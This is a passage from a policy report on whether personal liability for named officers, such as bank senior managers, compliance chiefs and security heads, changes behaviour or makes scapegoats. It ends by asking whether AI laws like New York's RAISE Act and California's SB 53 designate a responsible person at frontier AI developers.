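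If the company is close to collapse, its promise to indemnify the officer is worth little, and so is a court's order that it compensate the officer for being dismissed for refusing. Both signing and refusing therefore become riskier. An officer at such a company would be better protected if the compensation came from an insurer or a fund that the company had already paid into.

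## Has personal liability been shown to change behaviour?

Personal liability seems to change behaviour, and the clearest evidence comes from people who ran businesses and profited when those businesses took risks. Evidence on people whose job is to restrain risk, as an AI safety officer's would be, is scarcer and more mixed. When a law in India made independent company directors personally liable, they attended more meetings, but more of them also resigned. Managers have also reported how liability affected them, though often to the regulator that could punish them.

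### What British managers told their regulator

In early 2020 the PRA invited 140 banks and insurers to take part in a voluntary survey about the senior managers regime, then four years old, and 120 replied. According to the PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020), 94% of the senior managers who answered thought the regime had improved behaviour in the industry, as did 96% of the departments that ran it inside firms. A smaller share of the senior managers, 83%, saw an improvement in their own working practices and those of their immediate colleagues, and 14% saw no change.

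The 120 replies are enough to establish a majority this large if the PRA chose the firms fairly, although Reid's *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* objected that the sample covered less than a tenth of the roughly 1,500 firms concerned. A bigger weakness is that respondents were judging their own work, because the questions in each firm went to the senior manager responsible for introducing the regime and to the department that ran it. They were also answering a regulator that could investigate them. Reid's interviewees would only speak anonymously because they considered the subject sensitive. The PRA advised some caution in interpreting a regulator's survey of the firms it regulates.

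Surveys of bank employees are better evidence, because employees were judging their bosses and have less reason to praise the regime. The Banking Standards Board, an industry body, asked them every year whether senior leaders in their organisation took responsibility, especially when things went wrong. The share who agreed rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. However, the Board widened the range of staff it surveyed over those years, and the PRA cites no comparable figures for an industry without the regime, where the share might also have risen.

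Firms' records show less change than the survey answers do. Between 2014 and 2018, firms reported nearly 400 incidents that led them to cut somebody's bonus, but they already did this before the regime, and the PRA could not confirm that the regime had added anything. Firms must also notify the regulator when they discipline somebody for breaking the conduct rules. In about four and a half years, the PRA received 16 such notifications about senior managers, across around 7,850 senior manager posts. It called the number of notifications modest, which could mean either that senior managers rarely misbehaved or that firms rarely recorded it.

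Half the firms said that the regime had made the industry more averse to risk, a change many people would have welcomed after 2008. Several firms also said that decisions had improved because managers paid more attention to their responsibilities. But some attributed part of the caution to uncertainty about what they were supposed to document, and that kind of caution produces more paperwork without making anyone safer.

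The regime's clearest practical success may be in handovers between managers, which 94% of firms said had improved, probably because new managers can be liable for problems they inherit. Only 47% said their whistleblowing procedures had improved.

### Recruitment, according to employers

Personal liability may lead to worse appointments if it deters good candidates. In the PRA survey, 83% of firms said the regime had not made any senior role hard to fill. A few of the others named the head of operations and the chief risk officer, because those jobs cover so much. This deserves some attention because a chief risk officer is a bank's nearest equivalent to an AI safety officer. A few firms also thought fewer people were willing to become non-executive directors, who sit on the board without running the business. Other firms blamed a general shortage of skills.

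HM Treasury reported that, among the 58 responses to the government's consultation on reforming the regime, several firms said the UK's individual accountability rules deterred candidates from abroad, particularly from the United States. Respondents also complained about slow approvals, the difficulty of getting references from other countries, and British rules that delay bonus payments. The bonus rules could easily matter more to an American banker than a small risk of a fine.

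HM Treasury did not say how many candidates had turned down a job, and firms that wanted lighter regulation had an obvious reason to say that liability deterred people. It may still do so. To measure the effect, researchers need to see who leaves or refuses posts when liability changes, and a change in Indian law allowed them to do this.

### Watchdogs who left

Independent directors sit on a company's board to oversee its managers and have no part in running the company. Before 2013, Indian company law imposed personal liability on managing directors and others responsible for daily management, but not on independent directors. The Companies Act 2013 made independent directors liable for a company's wrongdoing if it happened with their knowledge and with their consent or connivance, or if they had not acted diligently. Courts applied this strictly, freezing directors' personal assets and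 rejecting the argument that independent directors had no role in day-to-day operations.

Naaraayanan and Meisner Nielsen (2021), in *Does Personal Liability Deter Individuals from Serving as Independent Directors?*, followed the boards of companies on India's National Stock Exchange from April 2009 to March 2016. The share of independent directors who left each year rose from 10.2% to 13.9% after a reform changed their personal liability. The increase came from people who resigned before their terms ended. Directors who worked in the business, whose liability the reform did not change, did not leave at a significantly higher rate, which makes it less likely that something else was driving people off boards.

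Independent directors left more often when a company faced a greater risk of lawsuits or regulatory action, was harder to monitor, or offered weak financial rewards for serving. The companies that most needed oversight were therefore more likely to lose independent directors. Directors were also more likely to give up all their independent directorships at once, and less likely to accept new ones.

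Directors with expert knowledge were more likely to leave, probably because they had reputations to protect. So were directors who had often missed meetings, whose departure was presumably a smaller loss. Naaraayanan and Meisner Nielsen estimate, from share price movements when directors were replaced, that the reform reduced the value of firms by 1.16%. This figure covers only shareholders' losses, and leaves out any benefit to other people whom a more careful board might have protected.

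The directors who stayed attended more meetings. This is evidence that liability makes people who oversee a company more diligent, but the turnover and attendance figures don't show whether directors blocked more bad decisions.

India reformed several other parts of company governance at about the same time. From October 2014 the market regulator restricted who could be an independent director and what they could earn, and required companies to review these directors' performance every year. Naaraayanan and Meisner Nielsen used a law firm's list of these reforms to test whether they could account for the resignations, and also tested whether advisers who tell shareholders how to vote had pushed directors out. They concluded that neither explained the result.

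An earlier episode suggests that fear of liability alone can change behaviour. In 2009 an accounting scandal broke at Satyam, a large Indian company. Chakrabarti and Subramanian (2012), in *Deterrence for Independent Directors and Corporate Boards*, found that independent directors left boards in large numbers after the scandal, and that both their share of seats and their quality fell. In 2011 the government confirmed that they were not liable for a company's breaches under the law of the time. Many had therefore left because of a risk smaller than they believed. A legislature that wants to keep good officers has to make clear both their duty and its limits.

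In the refusal model, an officer could only sign or refuse, but many of the Indian directors left. Leaving would be harder for an AI safety officer, who would lose a full-time job, whereas an independent director can give up one of several part-time posts. The deterrent effect might therefore appear mostly when candidates decline the post. Indian law also capped these directors' pay and prohibited companies from indemnifying them for wrongdoing. If the law allowed an AI developer to raise the salary to make up for the risk, the loss of candidates would probably be smaller than in India.

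### Bankers with less to lose

American common law originally gave a husband his wife's money and other personal property when they married, and his creditors could take them. During the nineteenth century, states passed laws that protected a wife's property. A banker who married after such a law therefore stood to lose less of his household's wealth than a colleague who had married before it.

*For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) studied New England banks between 1867 and 1880, comparing managers who married before and after marital property laws reduced the personal liability of newly married bankers. Banks whose managers had married after such a law borrowed more relative to their capital, took longer to recognise losses, and made more risky and fraudulent loans. They also lost more capital and deposits in the Long Depression, which began in 1873.

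This is a strong design because the date of a banker's wedding had little to do with the condition of his bank. Men who married after the laws were probably younger, and younger bankers may take more risks anyway, but age alone would not explain why the effects were greatest among the bankers whose liability had fallen most.

The New England bankers with less at stake were slower to admit that loans had gone bad. This runs against the worry behind aviation's just culture, that people who expect punishment hide their mistakes. Both can be true if the bankers were exposed to the loss itself. A bank manager who stands to lose family money when the bank fails wants to find bad loans early, but one who expects punishment for making them wants to keep them hidden.

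Unlike safety officers, these bankers ran the banks and made the loans. With less liability, they kept much of the gain from a risky loan and bore less of the loss. A safety officer on a fixed salary gains little from a risky release, so there is less greed for a penalty to restrain. The officer is usually tempted to give way to somebody else. The New England evidence therefore better supports a personal duty on an AI developer's chief executive than on its safety officer.

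### When American law reduced the risk

In 2001 Nevada passed a law that reduced the personal liability of companies' directors and officers. Donelson and Yust (2014) compared outcomes before and after the change. According to Naaraayanan and Meisner Nielsen's summary of the study, company value fell, chief executives' pay became less closely tied to performance, and companies more often had to correct accounts they had already published. Other American studies have linked insurance that reduces managers' liability to lower company value, more corrected accounts and higher borrowing costs. These studies are weaker evidence of cause, because companies that expect trouble may buy more insurance.

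Companies lost value both when Nevada took liability away and when India added it, but the two laws covered different people. Nevada's applied to the officers who ran companies as well as the directors who oversaw them, and Donelson and Yust could not tell which group had caused the decline. India's changed liability only for the overseers. One explanation for both results is that liability is useful for people who make the risky decisions, while for overseers, the harm from losing good ones may outweigh the gain in diligence. This fits the New England evidence, but two studies in countries with very different courts and insurance markets can't prove it.

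The United States also has a certification duty that looks more like the Qualified Person's. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires a listed company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify its accounts personally, and a knowingly false certificate can lead to prison. It is hard to attribute any improvement in American accounts after 2002 to certification, because the same Act set up a new regulator for auditors and tightened companies' internal controls, and the shock of the Enron scandal might also have had an effect. The executives are also certifying accounts of their own performance, whereas a Qualified Person certifies work that others have done.

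### What risk staff saw in Australia

Australia's Banking Executive Accountability Regime, like the British regime, gives named executives defined responsibilities. Sheedy and Canestrari-Soh (2023) studied it in *Does executive accountability enhance risk management and risk culture?*, using a survey and 41 interviews in 15 organisations. They report that senior executives felt more accountable under the regime, and that this encouraged slower, more deliberate thinking.

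In a presentation about the research, Sheedy described the 41 interviewees as executives in risk, compliance and assurance. Their work is close to an AI safety officer's. They spend much of it trying to get the attention of more powerful colleagues, so they were well placed to notice a change. But they also benefit from any rule that makes those colleagues listen, and may have viewed the regime favourably for that reason. The interviews cannot show how the same executives would have behaved without the regime.

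The Australian rules defined executives' responsibilities, but they also delayed part of their bonuses and let firms reduce those bonuses after bad outcomes. Executives who became more careful may have been thinking mainly about the money. An AI law that created a personal duty but left pay alone might therefore have less effect than the Australian interviews suggest.

The risk staff described a change in the people they advised, which suggests that a safety officer could benefit when someone else bears a personal duty. In the refusal model, a chief executive who is also liable has less reason to punish an officer for refusing. The Australian study was not designed to test this idea, but it supports it more directly than the evidence from New England banks, where the decision-makers themselves were at risk.

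### Chief executives and deaths at work in South Korea

Under South Korea's Serious Accidents Punishment Act, the people in charge of a business can be imprisoned if their neglect of safety duties causes a worker's death. The National Assembly passed it in 2021, after public anger over fatal accidents in which owners had received little or no punishment because the victims worked for contractors. It took effect in January 2022, at first only for businesses with at least 50 employees and construction projects above five billion won. The chief executives it covers control the safety budget, so they are more like aviation's accountable managers than its safety managers.

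Kim (2024) reported that deaths in workplace accidents fell by 7.1% in 2023, and that some analysts partly credited the Act but the government declined to. Construction, one of the most dangerous industries, was shrinking at the time. Bizhankook, a Korean news site, reported that new building projects fell by about 24% in 2023 and 6% in 2024, and concluded that the decrease in construction deaths could not be firmly attributed to the Act. The number of construction workers fell by only 0.4% and 2.3% in those years, so the downturn may not fully explain the decrease either.

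The Act covered larger businesses from 2022 and smaller ones only later, so comparing the change in death rates between the two groups is a better test than the national total. If both rates fell by the same amount, the Act probably made little difference in its first years. However, small firms that expected the Act to reach them later might have started preparing early, which would hide some of its effect. Deaths are also rare enough at any one company that a single large fire can distort a year's figures.

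Some firms seem to have responded by preparing to defend their bosses. Asia Business Daily's *Busy Preparing 'Bulletproof Documents' for the Boss* quoted a complaint that everyone on site was producing papers to protect the person at the top, and cited critics who thought companies cared more about avoiding liability than about safety. This is an anecdote and doesn't show how common the problem is. But people have an incentive to satisfy a duty on paper if they can, and the British firms that worried about documentation described a milder version of the same problem.

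The Act may also affect what companies invest in. A team led by Kyunghyun Kim of Keimyung University argued in the *Journal of Asian Economics* that stricter safety rules raise short-term costs and uncertainty and may discourage long-term investment, including investment with environmental or social aims (Asia Business Daily's *Keimyung University Professor Kyunghyun Kim's Team Empirically Analyzes*). If that is right, a chief executive who fears prison over this year's accidents may spend less on measures that would help in ten years. An AI developer could similarly favour the checks its officer has to certify over research into risks that no rule yet describes.

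### Why medicines and aviation are hard to test

None of these studies concerns a Qualified Person or an accountable manager. A controlled study of either would be difficult because the posts are compulsory, so researchers have no similar companies without one for comparison. Countries that joined the EU later adopted the Qualified Person at a known date, but they adopted the rest of EU medicines law with it. Fatal airline crashes are so rare that even a large improvement might take decades to detect.

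The effect of penalty size would be easier to test, because penalties for Qualified Persons differ between Member States. If harsher penalties make Qualified Persons more careful, those in stricter countries should refuse more batches, after allowing for differences in what the factories make. A researcher could also check whether Qualified Persons leave the profession sooner in those countries, as the Indian directors left their boards.

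A researcher could compare airlines whose accountable manager is the chief executive with airlines that appointed somebody else, and measure how quickly each group corrects the faults that auditors find. This would test the effect of the manager's power more than the effect of liability, though the two are hard to separate. The comparison could also be biased, because airlines choose whom to appoint, and those that take safety more seriously might choose differently.

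The airline study could start from the audit findings and staff reports that aviation authorities already collect. The medicines study would be much harder without a register of refused batches.

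## Who has been punished when a company with a named officer failed?

Only individual cases show what the person punished knew and could have stopped, because statistical studies look at how groups of managers respond to liability. Some of the fullest records come from the United States, where courts and regulators have acted against both the people who ran companies and those whose job was to restrain them.

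### Executives who had the power to prevent the harm

Park, the supermarket president, was convicted under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, which applies mainly to offences against public health and welfare. Under this doctrine, managers who had the power to prevent a violation can be held liable even if they did not know about it.

The Supreme Court set out the reasoning in *Dotterweich* in 1943. People cannot check the purity of medicines themselves, so the law may put the risk on somebody otherwise innocent who stands "in responsible relation to a public danger". Dotterweich, who ran a drug wholesaler, was fined $500 on each of three counts and given 60 days of probation. In *Park* the Court added that managers must correct the violations they find, but that their main duty is to set up measures to prevent them. The justices considered this demanding but fair, because managers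 take positions of authority voluntarily.

The doctrine attracted more alarm when it was used to send two egg producers to prison. In August 2010 officials traced a salmonella outbreak to Quality Egg, an Iowa company owned by Jack DeCoster, whose son Peter was chief operating officer. About 56,000 people may have fallen ill. *United States v. DeCoster* (2016), the Eighth Circuit appeal court's ruling on their sentences, describes the warnings they had received. Tests of the hens and barns had found salmonella since 2006, and increasingly often, but the company tested its eggs only once before a new federal rule took effect in July 2010. Inspectors found rodents in the laying areas and, in one building, manure piled to the rafters.

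The company pleaded guilty to bribing a federal inspector, among other offences. Father and son each pleaded guilty to a lesser offence as responsible corporate officers. Prosecutors accepted that their investigation had found nobody at the company who knew at the time that it was selling contaminated eggs. The trial judge fined each man $100,000 and sentenced him to three months in prison.

The DeCosters argued on appeal that it was unconstitutional to imprison them without guilty knowledge. Two of the three judges upheld the sentences, but both relied on a finding that the men were negligent in that they knew or should have known of the risk and the remedies. The DeCosters had already eliminated salmonella from their farms in Maine by following experts' advice. Judge Gruender wrote separately that *Park* always requires negligence, and that imprisoning an officer only for a subordinate's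 act would raise serious constitutional doubts. Judge Beam, dissenting, called the conduct "almost wholly nonculpable" and pointed out that neither Dotterweich nor Park had gone to prison. The full court refused to rehear the case, according to Katten's *DeCoster Rehearing Denied*.

Under this doctrine, a person's liability depends on how much power they had. A safety manager who can only advise has a good claim to have been "powerless", but an officer whose signature the law requires does not. If a legislature gave a safety officer a veto, the officer would therefore have more influence but would also be easier to convict.

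### Thomas Haider at MoneyGram

MoneyGram let people send money between its outlets, and swindlers used it to collect money from their victims. Thomas Haider was its chief compliance officer from 2003 to May 2008. He counts as a named officer because the Bank Secrecy Act, the main American law against money laundering, requires financial firms to designate someone to run their compliance programme. He oversaw the departments responsible for collecting fraud complaints and for reporting suspicious transactions to the government.

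In April 2007 the head of the Fraud Department gave Haider and other senior managers an analysis of 49 Canadian outlets. Over six months, these outlets had accounted for about 58% of all reported fraud in transfers to Canada. James Ugoh ran four of them, which had attracted 150 complaints and cost customers more than $300,000. He later admitted that almost all the money his outlets received came from fraud.

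Haider had "ultimate authority" to close outlets over fraud, according to the Justice Department's *Acting Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Settlement Of Bank Secrecy Act Suit*, but he left most of the 49 open after the Sales Department objected. Sales had also opposed a general policy for disciplining outlets with a high risk of fraud, and the company did not adopt one while he was there. He had organised the compliance programme so that the analysts who reported suspicious activity generally didn't see how many complaints each outlet had received.

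FinCEN, the part of the U.S. Treasury that enforces the Act, fined Haider $1 million in December 2014, and prosecutors sued to collect it. His lawyers argued that the Act did not make individuals responsible for a company's failures. The judge, David Doty, rejected this because the Act's wording allows penalties against a company's partners and directors, among others, Thomson Reuters reports. In May 2017 Haider admitted the failures and settled for $250,000 and a three-year ban on compliance work at any money transmitter. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's commentary, *A $250,000 Settlement with FinCEN Puts AML Compliance Officers in the Cross-Hairs* (2017), this appeared to be the first time FinCEN had sought to penalise an individual for mismanaging an anti-money-laundering programme.

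The government's accounts differ on how much power Haider had. When it brought a criminal case against the company in 2012, the Justice Department said senior management had rarely accepted the fraud team's recommendations because sales executives did not approve them. Reported frauds in the United States and Canada rose from 1,575 in 2004 to 19,614 in 2008. In the 2017 settlement, the government's position was that Haider had the power and failed to use it. Both accounts can be true if he had formal authority to close an outlet but would have had to fight the sales department each time he used it.

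MoneyGram forfeited $100 million in 2012. It had replaced its entire senior management team since 2009, according to Crowell & Moring's *MoneyGram International Inc Settlement of Criminal Charges May Have Far Reaching Compliance Implications*. FinCEN did not announce a penalty against any sales executive. The company later forfeited another $125 million, which the Justice Department's *MoneyGram International Inc. Agrees to Extend Deferred Prosecution Agreement, Forfeits $125 Million* attributes to significant weaknesses that remained in its anti-fraud programme. Haider had left long before, so his departure had evidently not fixed the problem.

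### Joe Sullivan at Uber

Joe Sullivan, a former federal prosecutor of computer crime, became chief security officer of the taxi company Uber in 2015. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, was already investigating an earlier theft of Uber's data. Sullivan supervised some of Uber's official answers to the FTC and testified to it about how the company encrypted its records.

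In the autumn of 2016 hackers got in by much the same route as before and downloaded the names and driving licence numbers of about 600,000 people. *United States v. Sullivan* (2025), the Ninth Circuit's ruling on Sullivan's appeal, describes what followed. Sullivan and a group of colleagues tracked down the hackers and paid them $100,000 through the programme that rewards outside researchers for finding security flaws. In return, the hackers promised to delete the data and signed a non-disclosure agreement that described the theft as research. Sullivan then approved new statements to the FTC that the data was encrypted, although the theft had shown that some of it was not.

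He told the chief executive, Travis Kalanick, that the hackers had signed, but did not tell Uber's general counsel. In 2017 he falsely told the next chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, that the hackers had not downloaded any data. Khosrowshahi learned the truth, fired him and made the breach public.

A jury convicted Sullivan in October 2022 of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of misprision, the crime of knowing about a felony and concealing it. A judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, according to the Justice Department's *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Sentenced To Three Years’ Probation*. Uber avoided prosecution by agreeing to help prosecute him, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Uber Settles 2016 Hacking Case With DoJ* reported. Prosecutors did not charge Kalanick.

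Sullivan argued on appeal that Uber had a duty to tell the FTC about the breach but he personally did not, so the jury should not have been allowed to convict him for staying silent. The Ninth Circuit did not decide whether silence alone would have been a crime. It held that a person who wilfully causes a company to break its duty of disclosure can be guilty without personally having that duty, and that the jury must have found Sullivan had done this. The ruling matters to anyone drafting a safety officer's duties, because it means an officer can go to prison for hiding something from a regulator even if no law requires that officer personally to disclose it.

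The court affirmed both convictions in March 2025 and refused a rehearing that November. Sullivan petitioned the Supreme Court in March 2026, and the justices listed the case for their private conference of 25 June, according to the docket in *Sullivan v. United States* (2026). In *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, Sauer, Duva and Laing (2026) urged them not to take it. The petition concerns only whether the trial judge adequately told the jury that it had to find a link between Sullivan's conduct and the FTC's proceeding. In it, Sullivan does not dispute that he kept the breach from the FTC.

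### Tim Brown at SolarWinds

SolarWinds makes software that companies and governments use to manage their computer networks. In December 2020 it emerged that Russian state hackers had hidden malicious code in its updates, which about 18,000 customers may have installed. Tim Brown was the company's head of security.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American listed companies, sued the company and Brown in October 2023. It accused them of deceiving investors, partly through a website statement describing strong controls over passwords and access. The SEC quoted internal messages and presentations in which Brown and his colleagues described weak security. In one presentation, Brown said the company's critical assets were in a very vulnerable state.

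A security chief's job includes writing down weaknesses so that the company will pay to fix them. The SEC used this security chief's records as evidence that he had known the public statement was false. If officers expect their records to be used this way, they have a reason to record less. The SEC would reply that he was free to write frank presentations but should not have put his name behind a public statement that contradicted them.

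In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case, including the claims about what the company had told investors after the attack, but let the fraud claim about the website statement go forward. The SEC dropped the remaining claims in November 2025 and cannot bring them again. Brown paid no penalty, and no court decided whether he had misled anyone, but he spent two years as a defendant in a fraud case. The SEC had warned the chief financial officer that he might face charges too, but it sued neither him nor the chief executive.

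### Andrew Siemaszko at Davis-Besse

Andrew Siemaszko was the engineer in charge of the reactor coolant system at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, but he was not a named officer. In March 2002, workers there found that leaking boric acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin stainless steel lining to hold back the coolant.

The previous August, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had asked operators of similar reactors about cracks that could cause such leaks. Some faced an early shutdown for inspection. FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, described its earlier inspections in its replies and won permission to keep operating until February. The replies left out that boric acid deposits had prevented staff from seeing the whole lid. Siemaszko had worked on cleaning and inspecting the lid in 2000, and he helped prepare the replies.

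The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission banned Andrew Siemaszko, an engineer at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, from nuclear work for five years. In 2008 a jury convicted him of concealing facts from the regulator and making false statements, and he received three years' probation and a $4,500 fine. David Geisen, a more senior engineering manager, had already been convicted, while a contractor, Rodney Cook, was acquitted. The company paid $28 million in 2006 to avoid prosecution, and prosecutors charged nobody above Geisen.

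Siemaszko's supporters said that he had asked for more time to clean the lid and that the company, which dismissed him in 2002, had made him a scapegoat. He had little say over how long the plant stayed shut for cleaning, but the jury convicted him over the replies, which he could have refused to help write.

### Which of them were scapegoats?

Whether any of them was a scapegoat depends on which failure they were punished for and whether they could have prevented it.

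| Person | Reason for the punishment | Could the person have prevented it? | Action against more senior people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack and Peter DeCoster | Negligent control of the business | Yes | They were the most senior |
| Haider | Leaving suspect outlets open, and keeping data from his analysts | Formally yes, but against opposition from Sales | None announced |
| Sullivan | Concealing a breach from the FTC | Yes | None |
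| Brown | None; the SEC dropped its case | No court decided | None |
| Siemaszko | Misleading the nuclear regulator | Yes | One manager convicted |

Sullivan and Siemaszko were punished for their own concealment. Each could have avoided the offence without a budget or a veto, by refusing to mislead the regulator. Siemaszko might have lost his job sooner if he had refused, which is a strong reason to protect people in his position, but he was still responsible for his false statements. Both men can fairly complain that they were treated worse than their superiors. If Kalanick was equally to blame, prosecutors should have charged him too.

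Haider's case is the hardest to classify, because he was probably at fault for part of what he admitted and a scapegoat for part of the fraud that continued around him. Where Sales overrode him in practice, he was punished for the company's choice. But he admitted that he had the authority to close the outlets, and nothing in the settlement suggests that Sales made him keep the complaint figures from his own analysts. Like Abarca at TSB, he settled, so no court tested his account of the pressure on him.

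Brown's case comes closest to what security officers fear, which is being accused over a weakness they had warned about. He was not legally punished, but the lawsuit still burdened him, and the law under which he was eventually cleared of most claims was uncertain while he was doing the job.

It is fair to hold an officer liable for concealment even if they have no power, because anyone can decline to lie, but they should be liable for the company's choices only if they could have changed them. A statute that sets the same penalty for both will frighten honest officers as much as dishonest ones.

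### Why a few famous cases are not a rate

These cases became well known because they were unusual, so they are weak evidence of how likely a compliance or security officer is to be punished. To calculate that, a researcher would need to know how many officers held such posts, how many of them worked at companies that had serious failures, and how many of those the authorities then pursued. The two fines published under the British senior managers regime, which covers thousands of posts, suggest a low risk.

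Counting only convictions misses many scapegoats and many people who deserved punishment, so it could bias the picture in either direction. A company can quietly dismiss an officer and blame them for a failure without any public record. There is also no case to count when an officer kept silent and was never found out, or when an officer's refusal prevented the harm.

The selection of cases also affects the pattern that superiors escape punishment. Journalists and lawyers pay more attention when a subordinate takes the blame alone, because it seems unjust. In *Park* and *DeCoster* the authorities prosecuted the people running the company, and at Helios Airways the Greek courts convicted the managing director. Prosecutors usually find it easier to prove a case against whoever wrote the misleading statement, whatever their rank, because the document is evidence.

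### What officers say about taking the job

Surveys show that many officers worry about liability, though most of the sponsors sell something to the people they survey. Proofpoint, which sells cybersecurity products, surveyed 1,600 chief information security officers in 16 countries for its 2024 *Voice of the CISO* report. Two-thirds were concerned about personal liability, and 72% said they would not join an organisation without directors' and officers' insurance or something similar. BlackFog, which sells software against data theft, reported in the same year that 70% of the security leaders it surveyed in Britain and the United States thought worse of the role because of stories about personal liability. About a third saw a no-win situation, in which they would face trouble inside the company if they reported a failing and prosecution if they did not.

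Compliance officers gave similar answers to DLA Piper, a law firm that defends companies and their managers. About four in five were at least somewhat concerned about personal liability in 2016, and about two in three were in 2017. The fall suggests that concern does not always grow, but the samples were small and may not have been comparable.

None of this shows how many people refuse the job. People can say they would insist on insurance without acting on it, and a candidate who gets the insurance may accept the job. The Indian directors who resigned when their liability increased are better evidence that liability can drive overseers away. The surveys do suggest what officers would want in exchange for the risk, though insurance that covers more than legal costs would weaken the deterrent.

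The surveys also rarely separate the two kinds of liability. An officer who read about Sullivan could reasonably fear prosecution after any data breach, even though the jury convicted him for hiding one. Prosecutors might reduce this fear without weakening the deterrent if they explained the difference more clearly in public.

### Limits on charging compliance officers

Compliance officers' representatives have proposed that regulators commit to tests they would apply before charging an officer. SEC officials had said that they generally acted against a chief compliance officer in three situations: when the officer took part in the misconduct, misled the regulator, or showed a "wholesale failure" to carry out their responsibilities. The first two are familiar kinds of personal wrongdoing, but the third worried the profession because it allows a regulator to judge, with hindsight, how well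 somebody did a difficult job.

The New York City Bar Association, a lawyers' body, published a framework in June 2021 that concentrates on the third situation. It asks the SEC to consider these questions before bringing a charge:

- Did the officer make a good-faith effort to do the job?
- Did the failure concern a central part of the compliance programme?
- Did it persist, or did the officer have several chances to correct it?
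- Did it breach a specific obligation, and had the SEC issued rules or guidance on that subject?
- Did something else make the conduct more serious?

The framework also lists mitigating factors, such as a lack of resources, structural obstacles in the company, and the officer's own disclosure of the problem. These factors matter most for separating scapegoats from negligent officers, because they directly concern how much power the officer had. In Haider's case, dealing with the fraud was central to his job, and he had more than a year to act on the analysis before he left. He would probably fail most of the main questions, but the resistance from Sales would count in his favour.

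FINRA, the industry body that supervises American stockbrokers, set a similar limit in a March 2022 notice. It will treat a chief compliance officer as liable for failing to supervise others only if the firm gave that officer supervisory responsibilities, not just the title, and the officer did not carry them out reasonably. This protection is simpler than the New York framework and probably stronger, because a written record can show whether the firm gave the officer that duty.

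The New York framework is a proposal that the SEC has not adopted. A regulator can also answer every question on the list in its own favour, since "good faith" and "central" are open to interpretation. In July 2022 Hester Peirce, an SEC commissioner who had long called for clearer standards, supported a charge against a compliance officer at a small investment adviser and worked through the framework's questions in a public statement on the case. Her statement gave other officers more explanation to compare with their own conduct than a settlement usually does.

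When FinCEN settled with Haider, its acting director, Jamal El-Hindi, argued that holding him accountable strengthened the profession by showing that compliance officers do not tolerate such behaviour among themselves. Personal liability also lets compliance officers refuse a request on the grounds that agreeing would break the law. But that argument works only if sales managers believe it, and a sales executive who overrules compliance and then sees the compliance officer pay the fine learns that someone else bears the risk. The New York framework does not address this, because all its questions are about the compliance officer. Before charging the officer, a regulator could also ask who overruled them and whether that person should be charged first.

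## Does any AI law or commitment already name a responsible person?

New York, California and the EU all regulate frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. All three place the duty and the penalty on the company. New York first enacted a version that required developers to designate responsible senior staff, then removed the requirement three months later. Britain comes closest to a personal duty, through two laws that were written for financial firms and online platforms but also cover some uses of AI.

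| Instrument | Who has the duty | Individuals it designates | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act, December 2025 version | Developer | "Senior personnel" chosen by the developer | Up to $10 million for the developer, then $30 million for later violations |
| RAISE Act, March 2026 version | Developer | Contacts who receive official inquiries | Up to $1 million for the developer, then $3 million |
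| California's SB 53 | Developer | None | Up to $1 million per violation for the developer |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Developers that sign | Holders of certain roles, chosen by the developer | None in the code, but the EU's AI Act allows fines on the developer |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Companies that sign | None, but it calls for an internal team and a board committee | None |
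| UK senior managers regime | Financial firm and senior manager | Senior managers | Fine, suspension or ban for the manager |
| UK Online Safety Act | Online service and, for some duties, its managers | A manager named at the regulator's request | Up to two years in prison for the manager |

### New York's "senior personnel"

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) required a developer to write a safety and security protocol before releasing a frontier model. The protocol had to "designate senior personnel to be responsible for ensuring compliance".

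This was much weaker than the regimes for medicines, aviation and banking. A company could spread the responsibility over several people, and no regulator had to approve them. The Act did not specify their qualifications, budget or power to stop a release, and it set no penalty for them. The developer had to publish its protocol but could redact it to protect employees' privacy, so the public might never have learned who they were. Still, an investigator would have known whom to question first, and the people designated could have cited the protocol when they asked for more staff.

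Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it. She had threatened to veto it or replace its whole text with California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, negotiated a compromise that used much of the Californian text. Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

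The New York State Legislature removed the duty to designate senior personnel in its amendment. It replaced the protocol with a "frontier AI framework", which must describe the developer's "internal governance practices" but need not say who is in charge of them. The only staff the developer must name are three contacts in a disclosure statement that it renews every two years. They receive government inquiries, a task that does not require seniority.

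According to *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, a comparison by the law firm Cooley, the amendment also removed a ban on releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This may matter more to a safety officer than the lost designation. Under the ban, an officer could have told the chief executive that a dangerous release was illegal, but now the officer can say only that it would breach the company's own framework. Failing to follow the framework violates the Act, but the company may change the framework first and has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification.

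Both versions leave a developer free to argue in court that another person was responsible for the harm. The definition of "person" includes individuals, so a company could try to blame one of its own staff, although courts normally treat what employees do at work as the employer's act.

New York could still bring back a named responsible person through regulation. The amended Act creates an office with rulemaking power in the state's Department of Financial Services. That department already requires many of the banks and insurers it supervises to have a chief information security officer. This officer and the most senior executive both sign a yearly statement on compliance. The new office could ask for a similar signature on AI safety reports. Requiring developers to create a post for the signatory would be harder to justify, because the office's express power to add requirements covers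 only reporting and publication.

### Protection without a duty in California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. It does not require developers to name a responsible person, but it protects the staff most likely to fill such a post. Employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents can report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the Act to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or their own manager, and the developer may not punish them for it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports.

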